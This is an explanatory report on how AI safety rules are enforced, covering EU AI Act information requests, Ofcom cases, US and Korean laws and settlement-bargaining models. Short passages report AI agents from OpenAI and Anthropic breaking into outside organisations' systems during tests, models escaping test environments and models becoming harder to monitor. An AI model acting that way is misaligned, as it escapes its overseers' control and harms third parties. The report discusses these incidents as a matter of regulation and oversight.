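# How much AI safety compliance can rest on informal resolution and rare enforcement

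## What counts as informal resolution, and what counts as enforcement?

AI safety rules require companies that build or run AI systems to assess and reduce the dangers of those systems. A public body usually supervises the companies. In the European Union, for example, the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Supervisors of AI are new, but regulators of pollution, privacy and consumer fraud have long dealt with companies that break rules. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, describe how officials usually obtain legal sanctions for only a small percentage of violations and handle most of those they detect with warnings, demands for a fix and repeat inspections. How much of AI safety compliance can rest on that pattern, and how often must a regulator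 use its harder powers for the softer ones to keep working?

Informal resolution means ending a suspected breach through contact, a warning or an agreed change, without a formal finding or sanction. Formal enforcement means using legal powers that bind or punish: compulsory orders, fines, court action, withdrawal of a product from the market, and prosecution. A single case can involve both, since a regulator may use a binding power during a case that it ends informally.

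### One case from start to finish

Transfer.it is a file-sharing service run by the company Mega. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires such services to assess the risk that people will use them for illegal content and to take measures against it. Ofcom, the online safety regulator that enforces the Act, opened a case on Transfer.it on 9 April 2026 as part of a wider programme on file-sharing services and child sexual abuse images.

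According to Ofcom's *Mega's compliance assurances in respect of Transfer.it* (2026), the regulator doubted that Mega's risk assessment was good enough and that Mega was running perceptual hash matching with a list of known abuse images from an expert source. Hash matching makes a digital fingerprint of each known abuse image and compares every upload with the list; the perceptual kind also catches images that are similar to a known one. The two concerns are connected because Ofcom recommends this technology to file-sharing services of any size if their own risk assessment correctly rates them as high risk, as its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025) explains. A service that rates its risk too low can therefore avoid the main safeguard.

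Mega engaged with Ofcom's questions, and Ofcom offered it compliance remediation, a set period in which a provider can fix a concern instead of facing an investigation. Mega revised its assessment of how likely offenders were to use the service and confirmed, within Ofcom's deadlines, that it had fully implemented perceptual hash matching for images and videos. Ofcom closed the case on 17 August, a little over four months after opening it, with "no further action at this time", and said it would keep monitoring whether the measures work. Ofcom's account relies on Mega's confirmation and mentions no test by Ofcom.

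Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024) sets out the steps Ofcom could have taken against Mega. It could have opened an investigation, in which a company has a legal duty to cooperate and can incur a penalty for failing to. If it then found reasonable grounds to believe that Mega had broken its duties, it could have issued a provisional notice, normally allowing at least 20 working days for a written reply. It could then have issued a confirmation decision, which is its formal finding of a breach, with orders to fix the problem and a fine of up to 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom can also ask a court to order other businesses, such as those that provide access to the service, to disrupt its operation in the UK.

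The public learned about the case on 4 September, 18 days after it had ended. Ofcom normally announces an investigation when it opens one. When it settles a concern by other means, it publishes only if it thinks users, citizens or the industry would benefit, and it generally doesn't decide whether the company broke the law. The September notice therefore describes Ofcom's concerns and Mega's changes but contains no ruling on whether Transfer.it was ever in breach. It lists Mega under the heading "Investigation into", though Ofcom settled the matter without opening one.

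### The steps a regulator can take

Compliance remediation is one of many steps a regulator can take. John Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* arranges these steps as a pyramid, with cheap, gentle responses at the broad base and coercive ones at the top. Regulators start at the base and move up when a response fails. The OECD recommends that legislation explicitly allow a range of responses, from a simple warning to prosecution.

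| Step | Does it bind the company? | Does it punish? | Do regulators usually publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and advisory letters | No, though the underlying law does | No | Guidance yes, individual letters seldom |
| Private dialogue | No | No | No |
| Request for information | Often; some carry penalties for silence, others only for false answers | Not in itself | Seldom |
| Warning letter | No | No | Seldom |
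| Agreed remediation | Not beyond the existing duties | No | Sometimes, at the regulator's choice |
| Reprimand | No | By censure only | In the UK, yes, for privacy cases |
| Commitments made binding by decision | Yes | No, but breaking them can bring a fine | Yes |
| Consent order | Yes | Sometimes includes a payment; later violations cost more | Yes |
| Formal finding with a fine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
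| Restriction or withdrawal from the market | Yes | Not by design, though it may cost more than a fine | Usually |
| Criminal prosecution | Yes, on conviction | Yes | Yes |

The lowest steps are often mass mailings. After age-check duties for pornographic sites took effect in January 2025, Ofcom wrote to services it understood to carry pornography to warn them that they might have to act immediately. Private dialogue is more tailored, and it includes the AI Office's talks with developers about how they meet their duties.

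A request for information is hard to classify as either informal resolution or enforcement. The regulator uses formal legal powers to demand information in writing, but the request doesn't determine guilt. Ofcom reserves the right to send one during compliance remediation, so an informal resolution can include a compulsory demand.

Commitments are harder to place because some are legally binding and others are not. Ofcom treats them as a non-statutory tool. *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026), by two Ofcom directors, reports that the social network X made commitments to protect UK users better from illegal hate and terror content. Ofcom will monitor these commitments, but if X falls short, Ofcom still has to consider an investigation or some other response. The European Commission can make commitments binding under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online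 platforms, as it did with the online marketplace AliExpress in June 2025. *Commission makes AliExpress' commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) explains that any breach of them is now automatically a breach of the Act and can lead to fines. The commitments run for five years, and an independent monitoring trustee reports on them.

The EU AI Act contains the same mechanism. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with a developer before the Commission requests any measures. If the developer of a model with systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU) offers to mitigate it, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The alternative is severe, since the same article lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.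 Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as a power to require those steps, and compares the commitments procedure to the one in EU competition law.

### Informal, negotiated and private are different things

"Informal", "negotiated" and "non-public" mean different things. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, often uses consent orders, which are negotiated but also public and legally binding. The FTC (2025) describes the procedure in a memo on its powers. The agency first investigates, generally in private. If it has reason to believe that a company broke the law, it may issue a complaint. The company can then sign an agreement without admitting liability, accept an order and give up its right to judicial review. The FTC puts the proposed order on the public record for comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make it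 final. A company that violates the final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, which Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* puts at $53,088.

Settlement means something different at Ofcom. The company must admit the breach in writing, accept a published finding, pay any penalty and give up its right to appeal. In return, it gets a discount on the penalty of up to 30% if the process starts before the provisional notice, falling to at most 10% at the latest stage. Ofcom says it does not negotiate over which breaches it will find or how large the penalty will be. A company reported to have "settled" with a regulator may therefore have made a full admission or none at all, depending on the country.

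Publicity varies just as much. In April 2026 Ofcom acted informally but entirely in public when it wrote to the services that children use most, listing demands and warning that enforcement would probably follow if they did not improve. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* records that in October Ofcom opened formal investigations into two adult services without naming either, because of the nature of the sites. A regulator can also change its rules on publication while the measure itself stays the same. Reprimands are one of the formal corrective powers of the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, alongside warnings, enforcement notices, fines and bans on processing data, as the law firm Cooley explains in *UK Information Commissioner's Office publishes details of reprimands*. The office did not normally publish reprimands until December 2022, when Eckersley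 (2022), in *Providing certainty on how we enforce the laws we regulate*, announced that the office would publish all of them from January 2022 onwards, unless it had a good reason not to.

Some cases begin as formal enforcement but end without a finding. In 2025, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into the company Novi over age checks on its site Joi.com. Novi added the checks, and Ofcom closed the case on 31 July 2026 without any finding because further action was no longer a priority, according to Reed Smith. Novi counts as formal enforcement if cases are classified by whether an investigation was opened, but it would be grouped with Mega if they are classified by outcome.

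### Why prosecution is a small part of the subject

Strictly speaking, to prosecute means to bring a criminal case in court, though people often use the word for any penalty. For the companies at issue here, the law tends to make prosecution a late step. Section 138 of the Online Safety Act, for example, makes it an offence to disobey, without reasonable excuse, certain requirements in an Ofcom confirmation decision relating to some duties that protect children. No offence of this kind can occur until Ofcom has investigated and made a finding, and the company has failed to comply with its decision.

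Section 199 sets a stricter test for offences of failing to comply with an information notice. Prosecutors can proceed only if Ofcom has issued a provisional notice and then a confirmation decision, the deadline has passed without compliance, and Ofcom has not already imposed a penalty for the same failure. A fine therefore rules out prosecution for that failure, so a regulator that wants a quick result has good reason to choose the fine.

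In April 2026 Ofcom published a decision against the message board 4chan with penalties totalling £520,000 for failures that included its risk assessment and its duties to protect children, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published confirmation decision against 4chan*. A count of prosecutions alone would miss those penalties, the AliExpress decision and the FTC's consent orders. For AI safety, the relevant measure is how often regulators use any formal power that binds or punishes, and prosecutions are a small part of that.

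### Three rates that are easy to confuse

"How often" also needs a denominator, and three are common. Sanctions per handled case is the number of penalties divided by the number of cases the regulator dealt with. Sanctions per breach divides by all breaches, including unreported ones. Sanctions per regulated company divides by all companies under the rules, most of which may be complying.

Informal resolutions can far outnumber enforcement actions. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 companies, and 400 of them have one breach each. The regulator hears about 100 of these breaches. It closes 99 cases with an agreed fix and fines one company.

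- Sanctions per handled case: 1 in 100.
- Sanctions per breach: 1 in 400.
- Sanctions per regulated company: 1 in 1,000.

The regulator can truthfully report that it resolved 99% of its cases informally. Even if every fix is real and the fined company also complies, three quarters of the breaches would continue, 300 out of 400.

If only 110 of the 1,000 companies had been breaking the rule, and the regulator had handled the same 100 cases in the same way, it would again report 99%, but only 10 breaches would continue. The rates of sanctions per handled case and per company would also stay the same. Only the rate of sanctions per breach would change, to 1 in 110, and nobody can calculate that rate from the regulator's files, because they hold only the breaches that came to its attention.

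The rate per handled case is also easy to change by accident. If the first regulator also counted 900 advisory letters as cases, its sanction rate would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 even though no company had changed its behavior. And if 30 of the 99 companies quietly went back to their old practices, 330 breaches would continue, but the resolution rate would stay at 99% unless somebody checked. So Ofcom's promise to keep watching Transfer.it matters more than the closing of the case.

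Real figures usually include only some of these numbers. Ofcom regulates over 100,000 companies. In the 18 months to August 2026, it investigated more than a hundred apps and other online services, and by then it had imposed fines of more than £6 million. That is roughly one service under investigation for every thousand companies, though one company can run several services. Ofcom did not publish, alongside those figures, a total for the concerns it had settled through letters, meetings and remediation, so a rate per handled case can't be calculated from them. The number of breaches among the 100,000 companies is unknown.

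## How have AI safety rules been enforced so far?

The EU's AI Office has the widest formal powers of any body that supervises AI developers. It held private talks with developers for a year before the European Commission could also compel answers and impose fines. In the first four months with those powers, to early December 2026, the Commission sent information requests but fined no developer of a general-purpose model. Most comparable rules in the United States and South Korea carry much smaller penalties, and some carry none.

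### A year of duties without penalties

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's site WSGR Data Advisor.

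For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce these rules. Many developers signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign the code.

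The AI Office spent the year on private talks with developers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's help page for the Act calls them a "first tool of choice" and says they would continue, and perhaps intensify, after enforcement powers began. The formal powers are for cases that the dialogues do not settle, as in Braithwaite's pyramid.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the talks worked. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes that year's supervision as "very cooperative", but Mätzler's firm represents developers, so this is one side's view. The Commission's page mentions dialogues meant to improve safety practices without giving their number or an example of a practice that changed.

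The training summaries allow a rough check, because developers have to publish them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reports that many developers had published only sketchy information or nothing at all. Some had also left the Commission's informal questions about copyright unanswered. So after a year of contact without penalties, some companies had not even replied, on a duty that is easy to meet. This doesn't show that the safety talks also failed, because they involved fewer companies, which had made more commitments and had more to lose from a bad relationship with Brussels.

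### The powers that began in August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and answers from any developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel of independent experts raises an alert about a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model. According to Lawfare, the evaluation can include access to the source code and can use outside experts. The Commission can then ask the developer to make changes or even withdraw the model from the market.

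Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare puts the 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A Reuters story carried by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), mentions fines of up to 7% in connection with the Commission's information requests, but that cap applies to practices the Act bans outright (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). The duties of model developers fall under the 3% cap.

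A company can challenge a fine if the regulator skipped a procedural step. The Commission adopted detailed procedural rules for cases about models on 20 July 2026, according to Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026), less than two weeks before the powers began. It is further behind on AI systems, the products built on top of models. An amending law that took effect on 27 July gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. National authorities supervise most other systems. In November the procedural rules for the AI Office's cases about systems were still a draft, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) suggested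 changes to it.

The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers inside AI companies and for businesses that build on other companies' models. These may turn out to matter as much as the fines, because a regulator that relies on dialogue learns mainly what the developer chooses to tell it.

### What the first formal requests asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. News reports differ on who received which questions. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that, according to a Commission spokesman, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv links that figure to copyright questions and reports separately that some developers of the most advanced models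 received questions about safety. Mätzler describes additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

These accounts are consistent if about 30 companies received general questions and a smaller group also had to answer questions about safety. None of the accounts gives the size of the smaller group, so they don't show that the EU has examined the safety practices of 30 companies.

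The safety questions, as Virkkunen described them to Euractiv, covered:

- how developers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included Chinese companies. She told Euractiv that the requests had not gone to every developer because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them over the previous months. Talking to the AI Office can therefore spare a developer a formal demand, which gives companies a reason to talk early and suits a regulator with few staff. It also means that receiving a request is weak evidence that a company is in trouble, since the Commission may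 have sent it merely because it knew little about the company. The Code of Practice creates a similar incentive. Lawfare notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that sign can expect more trust, while those that do not can expect more numerous and more detailed information requests.

Each request was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law and under the Digital Services Act, a simple request carries penalties only for false answers, and the Commission must issue a binding decision before it can punish a refusal to answer. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission can send a second request if a company ignores the first, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine. The August letters were therefore a formal step, but the Commission would need to take one more before it could penalize a company for not replying.

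### From a private briefing to a possible investigation

One case has visibly escalated. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests, and both had told the Commission privately before the news became public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that the two companies would supply more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". About ten weeks later, on 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had followed up formally by demanding information from both companies, this time naming them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the Commission did so because the AI Office had judged the documents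 the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's new questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

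On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. But the Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If an investigation opens in December, it will come more than four months after the companies' disclosures.

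This sequence partly supports both sides of the argument about informal methods. The private channel worked in that officials heard about serious incidents before the public did. But the companies briefed the Commission only days before it gained the power to fine them, so nobody can tell how much of their openness came from goodwill and how much from the approaching deadline. The voluntary documents were also not enough. The Commission had to formally request the rest, and it is still unknown whether it got full answers.

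The Act's research exemption could also weaken the Commission's position, because the incidents happened during tests. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Virkkunen told Reuters that the law covers a model's entire lifecycle.

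The answer also affects other developers. If the exemption covers testing before release, the Commission cannot credibly threaten developers over the stage at which they first run their most capable models. It could still talk to them about that stage, but they would be free to end the discussions. If the exemption is narrower, the Commission can back its dialogues about testing with the same fines that apply under the rest of the Act.

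### Staff and pace

The size of a regulator's staff limits how many companies it can threaten with investigation. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, with 34 people in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Politis gives a combined 71 for the same two teams. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen had told the European Parliament in June that more than 40 people worked on AI safety, most of them with technical backgrounds. The figures differ slightly by date and source, but they put the safety team at about 40, little more than one person for each company that received a request in August. The same people also run the dialogues and would run any evaluation of a model.

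More staff are on the way, but more slowly than some coverage suggested. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described 38 additional people who would begin monitoring companies. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed those posts, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

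Critics object less to the Commission's use of dialogue than to its timetable for going further. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the AI Office to use its powers early and, because only about 35 people work on enforcement, to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in the autumn that enforcement was not at the level he would like. In November several research and advocacy groups urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with every further step the law allows, up to fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the capacity to check what companies report, since the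 strictest duties rest on the companies' own declarations, a weakness that Ofcom's settlement with Mega shared.

Four months without a fine from the AI Office is too short to conclude that the threat of fines is empty. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Lawfare argues that the proceedings still changed how platforms behaved, because companies saw that the Commission would act. By that standard, a formal investigation is the sign of enforcement to look for in the AI Office's first year, and a fine would be unusually fast.

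The Digital Services Act team was larger than the AI Office's and could draw on the Commission's long experience of competition cases, so in this respect the comparison makes the AI Office look stronger than it is. Political pressure has also grown. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so they may reasonably wonder whether the Commission would risk that reaction again.

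### Smaller fines in California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

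The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is small by European standards. Under the AI Act, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, a few hundred times as much. SB 53 also turns a company's own safety promises into legal duties, but the company writes those promises and can make them vague enough that they are hard to break.

In February 2026, in an exchange reported by Fortune, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. It replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined such cybersecurity skills with the ability to act independently for long periods, and said it was confident it had complied. The accusation came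 from outside government, and SB 53 does not create a supervisor like the AI Office, which holds regular talks with developers. If the attorney general's office settles such questions quietly, the public has no routine way to find out.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar in content but applies only from 1 January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, so New York may move closer to the European model of continuing supervision.

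South Korea went furthest in putting guidance before punishment. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government announced that it would impose none for at least a year and would advise companies instead. Companies were in much the same position during the EU's first year because the Commission did not yet have the power to fine them. In both cases, companies knew in advance that they would not be fined for breaches during the first year, and they knew roughly when that would change.

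### Voluntary promises and how far companies kept them

At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed a set of these, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should check against. It is easy to verify whether a company has hired an auditor, which gives the accord an advantage over looser pledges.

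In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and sharing information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) graded each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

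A company could protect its models well and still score zero, because the method gives credit only for what companies make public, and they have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. The scores are therefore better evidence about disclosure than about safety. Even so, they show that voluntary compliance is uneven. Companies made the same promises and faced no penalty for breaking them, but some documented most of what they had pledged and others very little.

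Starting in 2024, twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, launched at a summit in Seoul, and agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Ten months after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That is a respectable result for a promise with no sanction behind it, but eight companies had still not published a framework, even though anyone could check whether they had.

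Neither count includes a comparison group, so they can't show how much a credible threat of enforcement would have increased compliance. They do give a rough baseline of about half for compliance with rules that have little or no enforcement, and the companies that attract the most public attention are often among the most compliant.

| Regime | Informal tools | Maximum penalty | Formal sanctions by early December 2026 |
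|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical compliance dialogues, Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | No fines; information requests to more than 30 companies; investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly in preparation |
| California, SB 53 | No regular dialogue in the law; companies publish their own frameworks | $1 million per violation | No penalty when the first public allegation appeared in February 2026 |
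| New York, RAISE Act | Oversight office planned | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None possible before 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Guidance and advice | 30 million won | Government promised no fines until at least January 2027 |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments, outside auditors | None | None available |

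## Why do companies and regulators settle?

Several developers kept in close contact with the AI Office during a year when it could not fine them, but they knew when that year would end. Legal scholars and economists have studied such negotiations mainly in private disputes. Their central idea is that each side judges an offer by what it expects to happen if the talks fail.

The idea got its usual name from a study of divorce. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, noted that probably fewer than one in ten American divorces involved a dispute that a court had to decide. The other couples divided their money and their time with the children themselves. Each spouse had some idea of what a judge would order if they didn't agree, and no reason to accept less. The law gave both of them "bargaining chips", even when no judge looked closely at the case.

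A company facing a regulator makes the same comparison. Its alternative to a deal is the formal process, which can include an investigation, a decision with a fine, and a court appeal.

### The settlement range

A company that fights pays its own legal costs either way, plus the fine if it loses. The most it will pay to settle is therefore its chance of losing times the fine, plus its legal costs. The regulator also spends money on a fight but collects the fine only if it wins, so the least it will accept is its chance of winning times the fine, minus its costs.

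Suppose a company and a regulator both estimate a 60% chance of a €100 million fine, and that contesting the case would cost the company €10 million and the regulator €5 million.

- The company will pay up to 0.6 × 100 + 10 = €70 million.
- The regulator will accept 0.6 × 100 − 5 = €55 million or more.

Any settlement between €55 million and €70 million leaves both sides better off than a fight. The range is €15 million wide because settling saves both sides' costs, which total €15 million. Daughety and Reinganum (2012) work through a private lawsuit the same way in *Settlement*. If the plaintiff has an even chance of winning damages of 100 and each side's costs are 10, the range runs from 40 to 60.

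Where the deal falls within the range depends on the bargaining. In the lawsuit, a plaintiff who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand gets 60, and a defendant who can make a single final offer pays 40. If neither side has that advantage, a standard solution by the mathematician John Nash splits the saved costs equally, which gives €62.5 million in the regulator's case. Under an equal split, the side with the higher costs does worse. This matters for a small regulator, because each contested case takes staff away from other work. If that raised the regulator's real cost of contesting a case to €25 million, its minimum would fall to €35 million and the even split to €52.5 million.

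If the chance of a fine falls to 30%, the settlement range becomes €25 million to €40 million. It is as wide as before, so both sides have as much reason to settle, but the amount paid roughly halves. Someone who counted only the number of settlements would miss this drop.

The terms of an informal settlement depend on what each side expects from open proceedings. Legal uncertainty can change those expectations a great deal. For example, it is unsettled whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Suppose a company expects a 60% chance of losing if the Act's research exemption does not apply, and sees a 50% chance that the exemption protects it. The company will then bargain as if its chance of losing were 30%.

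### Why some cases still end in a fight

Some cases are fought to the end even though settling would save the two sides a combined €15 million. One explanation is that they forecast the result differently. If the regulator puts its chance of winning at 70%, it wants at least €65 million. If the company puts the same chance at 50%, it will pay at most €60 million, so no deal is possible. In general, the sides fight when the regulator's estimate exceeds the company's by more than their combined costs divided by the fine, which is 15 percentage points for a €100 million fine. With a fine of €300 million and the same costs, a gap of 5 points would be enough, so larger fines can make settlement harder.

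*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) models which cases produce such gaps. As Klerman and Lee explain in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), the model places each case on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard, and both sides estimate that position with some error. If the conduct was plainly lawful or unlawful, small errors hardly matter because both sides can see who would win. Close to the standard, the same errors produce very different forecasts of the outcome, so in the model close cases go to court and clear ones settle. In one of Klerman and Lee's illustrations, two estimates one standard deviation apart produce forecasts that differ by 34 percentage points if one estimate is exactly on the standard, but by only about 2 points if both are well to one side of it.

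The model assumes that both sides know the legal standard and disagree only about the facts. Under a law as new as the AI Act, they can also disagree about the standard, so their forecasts can differ more.

A standard objection in economics to such explanations is that two rational opponents who learn that their forecasts conflict should each take the other's view as evidence and move closer together. But Daughety and Reinganum also cite laboratory experiments in which people in a dispute kept forecasts that favoured their own side.

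#### What only the company knows

A company usually knows more than the regulator about how bad its own conduct was. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) showed how unequal information can prevent a settlement. In the version described in *Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014), the defendant knows its chance of losing, while the plaintiff knows only the range of possible chances and makes a single settlement demand. Defendants who expect to lose accept it, and those with a good defence refuse.

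Suppose a regulator suspects a group of companies. Half of them were careless and would lose a fight with 80% probability, and the other half were careful and would lose with 20% probability. The fine and the costs are the same as in the first example. A careless company will pay up to €90 million and a careful one up to €30 million, but the regulator can't tell them apart. If it demands €30 million, every company pays. If it demands €90 million, the careless companies pay and the careful ones fight, which brings the regulator an average of €15 million per fight after costs. The average across all cases is then €52.5 million, so the higher demand is better for the regulator, even though half of its cases end in a fight.

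Ofcom's discount of up to 30% for early settlement should sort companies in a similar way. With the full discount on a €100 million fine, a company would pay €70 million. If contesting the fine would add €10 million in legal costs, the company should settle only if it thinks it has at least a 60% chance of losing. At the latest stage, when the discount is at most 10%, the threshold rises to at least 80%. These figures leave out any losses from admitting the breach, which Ofcom also requires. Those losses would raise both thresholds.

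A regulator that can find out what a company knows has less need to go to court. Daughety and Reinganum describe a 1989 model by Joel Sobel in which a defendant must disclose its private information before the final round of bargaining. Disclosure always made a trial less likely, the plaintiff better off and the defendant worse off. The AI Office's information requests could have the same effect if companies answer them fully. But the requests it sent in August 2026 carried penalties only for false answers, so a company with something to hide could still gain by saying little.

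The bargaining changes again if the better-informed side makes the offer. In a 1986 model by Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, a plaintiff who alone knows the size of its losses makes a settlement demand. The defendant refuses high demands more often than low ones, because otherwise plaintiffs with small losses would demand as much as those with large ones. The EU's commitments procedure is similar in that the developer, the better-informed side, proposes how it will reduce a risk. By the same logic, the Commission has to reject modest offers some of the time, or every developer would gain by describing its problem as small.

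#### Threats that are not worth carrying out

All of these calculations assume that the regulator's threat is credible, meaning the company believes the regulator is able and willing to go through with the fight. In the first example, fighting would cost the regulator more than it could expect to gain if its chance of winning were below 5%.

Settlement can weaken the regulator's threat to fight. In the earlier example of careless and careful companies, if all the careless companies settle, only the careful ones are left. If a fight costs the regulator €25 million and brings in €20 million on average against a careful company, the regulator would lose €5 million on each case and would prefer to drop it. The careless companies can work this out too, which gives them a reason to refuse to settle. The threat holds only if enough of them refuse that the remaining cases are worth pursuing, which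 is about one in eleven careless companies in this example.

Nalebuff (1987), in *Credible Pretrial Negotiation*, found that a plaintiff can weaken its threat to go to trial by asking for too little. Defendants with poor defences accept a low demand, so a refusal suggests that the plaintiff's case is weak. The plaintiff has to demand more to keep the threat believable. A regulator that makes generous early offers therefore gives up money and is also left with its weakest cases.

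Franzoni's *Prosecutorial discretion and criminal deterrence* (1995) applied the problem to public enforcement. The enforcer offers a settlement and, if the company refuses, decides how hard to investigate. It cannot commit in advance to a thorough investigation. Suppose the fine is €100 million, the company has an even chance of being guilty, and an investigation certain to convict a guilty company would cost €100 million. In Franzoni's model, the enforcer's best offer is then about €21 million. A guilty company that refuses faces a 21% chance of conviction. Without a settlement stage, the enforcer would investigate harder and the chance would be 25%.

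Franzoni concludes that settlements save enforcement costs but increase violations. The result depends partly on the assumption that the enforcer wants to recover money cheaply and gives no weight to deterrence. A regulator that cares about its reputation would investigate harder than the model predicts.

Small maximum fines can also weaken the threat of a lawsuit. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If suing over one violation cost the state $1 million and the state had a 60% chance of winning the full fine, it would lose $400,000 on average, so the attorney general would need a reason other than money to sue.

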